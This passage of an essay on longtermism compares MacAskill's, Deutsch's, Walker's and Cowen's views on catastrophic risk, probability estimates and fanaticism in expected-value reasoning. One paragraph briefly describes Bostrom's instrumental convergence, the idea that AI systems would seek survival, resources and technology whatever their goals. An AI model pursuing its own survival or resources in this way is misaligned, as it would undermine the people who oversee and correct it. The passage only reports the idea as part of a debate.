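He also favours robust choices, which look good on many views of how the future might go. One is to reduce the risk of war between great powers, because war makes people reckless about almost every other danger. Another is clean energy, which he told 80,000 Hours has six benefits, including fewer deaths from air pollution and less oil money for dictators.

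When Wiblin asked for the strongest arguments against longtermism, MacAskill said he worries most that people in 100 years may find a basic mistake in today's priorities. He gave the example of the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted Britain to leave coal in the ground for later generations. Mill and his colleagues badly underestimated the reserves, and their plan might have slowed the Industrial Revolution. Deutsch's point about forecasting energy in 1900 is very similar.

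In practice, Deutsch and MacAskill agree on a good deal. Both want much more work on defences against engineered pandemics. Deutsch also told Walker that he knew of no disagreement he had with Bayesian decision theory, which tells people how to act on their probabilities. Walker raised an objection to that theory from the economist Ken Binmore, who holds that it works only in "small worlds", where people can consider all the possibilities in advance, and not in large ones such as the macroeconomy. The next million years are surely a large world. MacAskill comes close to admitting this in his case for robust choices, where he assumes that planners foresee only a fraction of what could happen.

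MacAskill and Deutsch still disagree about whether probability estimates for future catastrophes mean anything. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he puts the chance of a third world war in his lifetime at 20%, or maybe one in three, and the chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation at about 0.5%. By Deutsch's standard, these estimates look like prophecy. But Deutsch wants humanity to learn how to build nuclear-powered spaceships to stop asteroids from unexpected directions, and he says nobody can estimate the chance of such an asteroid. Anyone choosing between those spaceships and vaccines needs some idea of which danger is more likely. MacAskill's estimates may be poor, but by giving them he lets other people see and criticise his assumptions, which a follower of Popper should welcome.

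### Does more knowledge make the world safer?

Deutsch's remedy for catastrophic risks is to learn faster. Walker asked him about Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares inventing things to drawing beads from an urn. White beads are beneficial, but a black one destroys civilisation unless governments have extraordinary powers to prevent it. Deutsch replied that each white bead reduces the number of black ones, because fundamental knowledge protects people from dangers they haven't met yet. He said that earlier civilisations died because they lacked a little knowledge about hygiene or irrigation, and that none died from too much science. That record is weak evidence, because humans have only recently become able to destroy themselves. Singer, in his interview with Walker, dated this ability to perhaps the 1960s.

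In late 2023, Walker hosted Deutsch and Steven Pinker on The Joe Walker Podcast for *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. They discussed AGI and "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, among other subjects. In *2023 Retrospective*, Walker named two points of his own that he felt the conversation had missed. He had wanted to ask Pinker about "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea that AI systems with very different final goals would all have reasons to seek survival, resources and better technology.

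Walker also doubted that good ideas can always outpace bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence. In his extreme example, no wall could protect a civilisation from an enemy that launched black holes at it. A single malicious or incompetent person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He added that his thoughts on this weren't fully formed.

MacAskill was closer to Deutsch in 2022, when he told Wiblin he didn't think slower technological growth would make the world safer, but his 2025 warning that institutions may not keep up with AI is more like Walker's worry. Some of the projects he favours would strengthen defence in particular, such as a kind of ultraviolet light that could sterilise the air in a room and might work against new viruses.

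### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Even someone who knew the exact probabilities would face a further problem, fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain, ordinary good. Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10^15 people. The gamble has an expected value of 10^15 ÷ 10^10, or 100,000 lives, which is 100 times that of the certain rescue. But if you take the gamble, you will almost certainly save nobody.

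Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose you would always let your chance of success fall to 99% of what it was in order to save ten times as many people. Each swap seems sensible, but about 2,300 of them turn a certainty into a 1 in 10 billion chance. To stop earlier, you have to refuse a swap that looks just like the one before. MacAskill told Greenberg that every known solution to the problem has very unintuitive implications.

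Cowen pressed MacAskill on a related case in their Conversations with Tyler interview. A demon offers a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it all. Accepting has an expected value of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times what we have now. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, had told Cowen he would accept. MacAskill's instinct was to refuse, but he admitted that refusing is hard to defend, because it seems to imply that the world is already nearly as good as it could be.

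MacAskill said he would want much better odds, so Cowen offered 90% but required 200 rounds. Each bet looks attractive on its own, but together they amount to the fanatic's gamble, with a 0.9^200 chance of surviving every round (about 1 in 1.4 billion) and an expected value of 1.8^200 (about 10^51) times what we have now.

Cowen concluded that utilitarian reasoning works only at a middle scale, for questions such as rent control and tariffs. MacAskill found that limit ad hoc because nothing obvious changes between a thousand lives and a million. He suspects the problem is multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values. He also refuses to chase a one in a trillion chance of an infinitely good heaven, even though its expected value is infinite, and calls this getting off "the train to crazy town". But he has no rule for when to reject such reasoning either, so his position is about as ad hoc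 as Cowen's.

His better reply is that longtermism doesn't depend on the fanatic's gamble. He told Greenberg that he wouldn't promote longtermism if it relied on a one in a billion billion chance of helping 10^60 people. The risks he worries about are much more likely than that. Greenberg objected that one person's chance of making a difference is still tiny, and MacAskill answered that people wear seat belts for a one-mile drive, even though the risk of dying is about 1 in 300 million. Greenberg pointed out that the seat-belt figure comes from real data.

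Suppose 10,000 people could cut the risk of a pandemic catastrophe, which MacAskill puts at 0.5%, by a tenth, the sort of reduction he thinks a committed group could achieve. Each person would then have a 1 in 20 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, which would save 400 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. If these estimates are roughly right, the weaker form of longtermism doesn't depend on fanaticism. The objection is a bigger problem for strong longtermists, because someone who gives up saving 1,000 people for certain to take that 1 in 20 million chance, on the grounds that trillions of future lives depend on it, is reasoning much as the fanatic does.

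In the Singer interview, Walker raised almost the opposite worry, that effective altruists who base career advice on how often people succeed might talk them out of the long shots that lead to breakthroughs. Singer said Walker might be right and that the question was empirical. Expected value doesn't in itself favour safe careers, since a 1% chance of a discovery worth 1,000 units has an expected value of 10, which beats a certain 5. MacAskill suggested to Greenberg that the movement might put about 75% of its effort into what seems most important and 25% into open exploration, which would leave some room for people with unlikely ideas.
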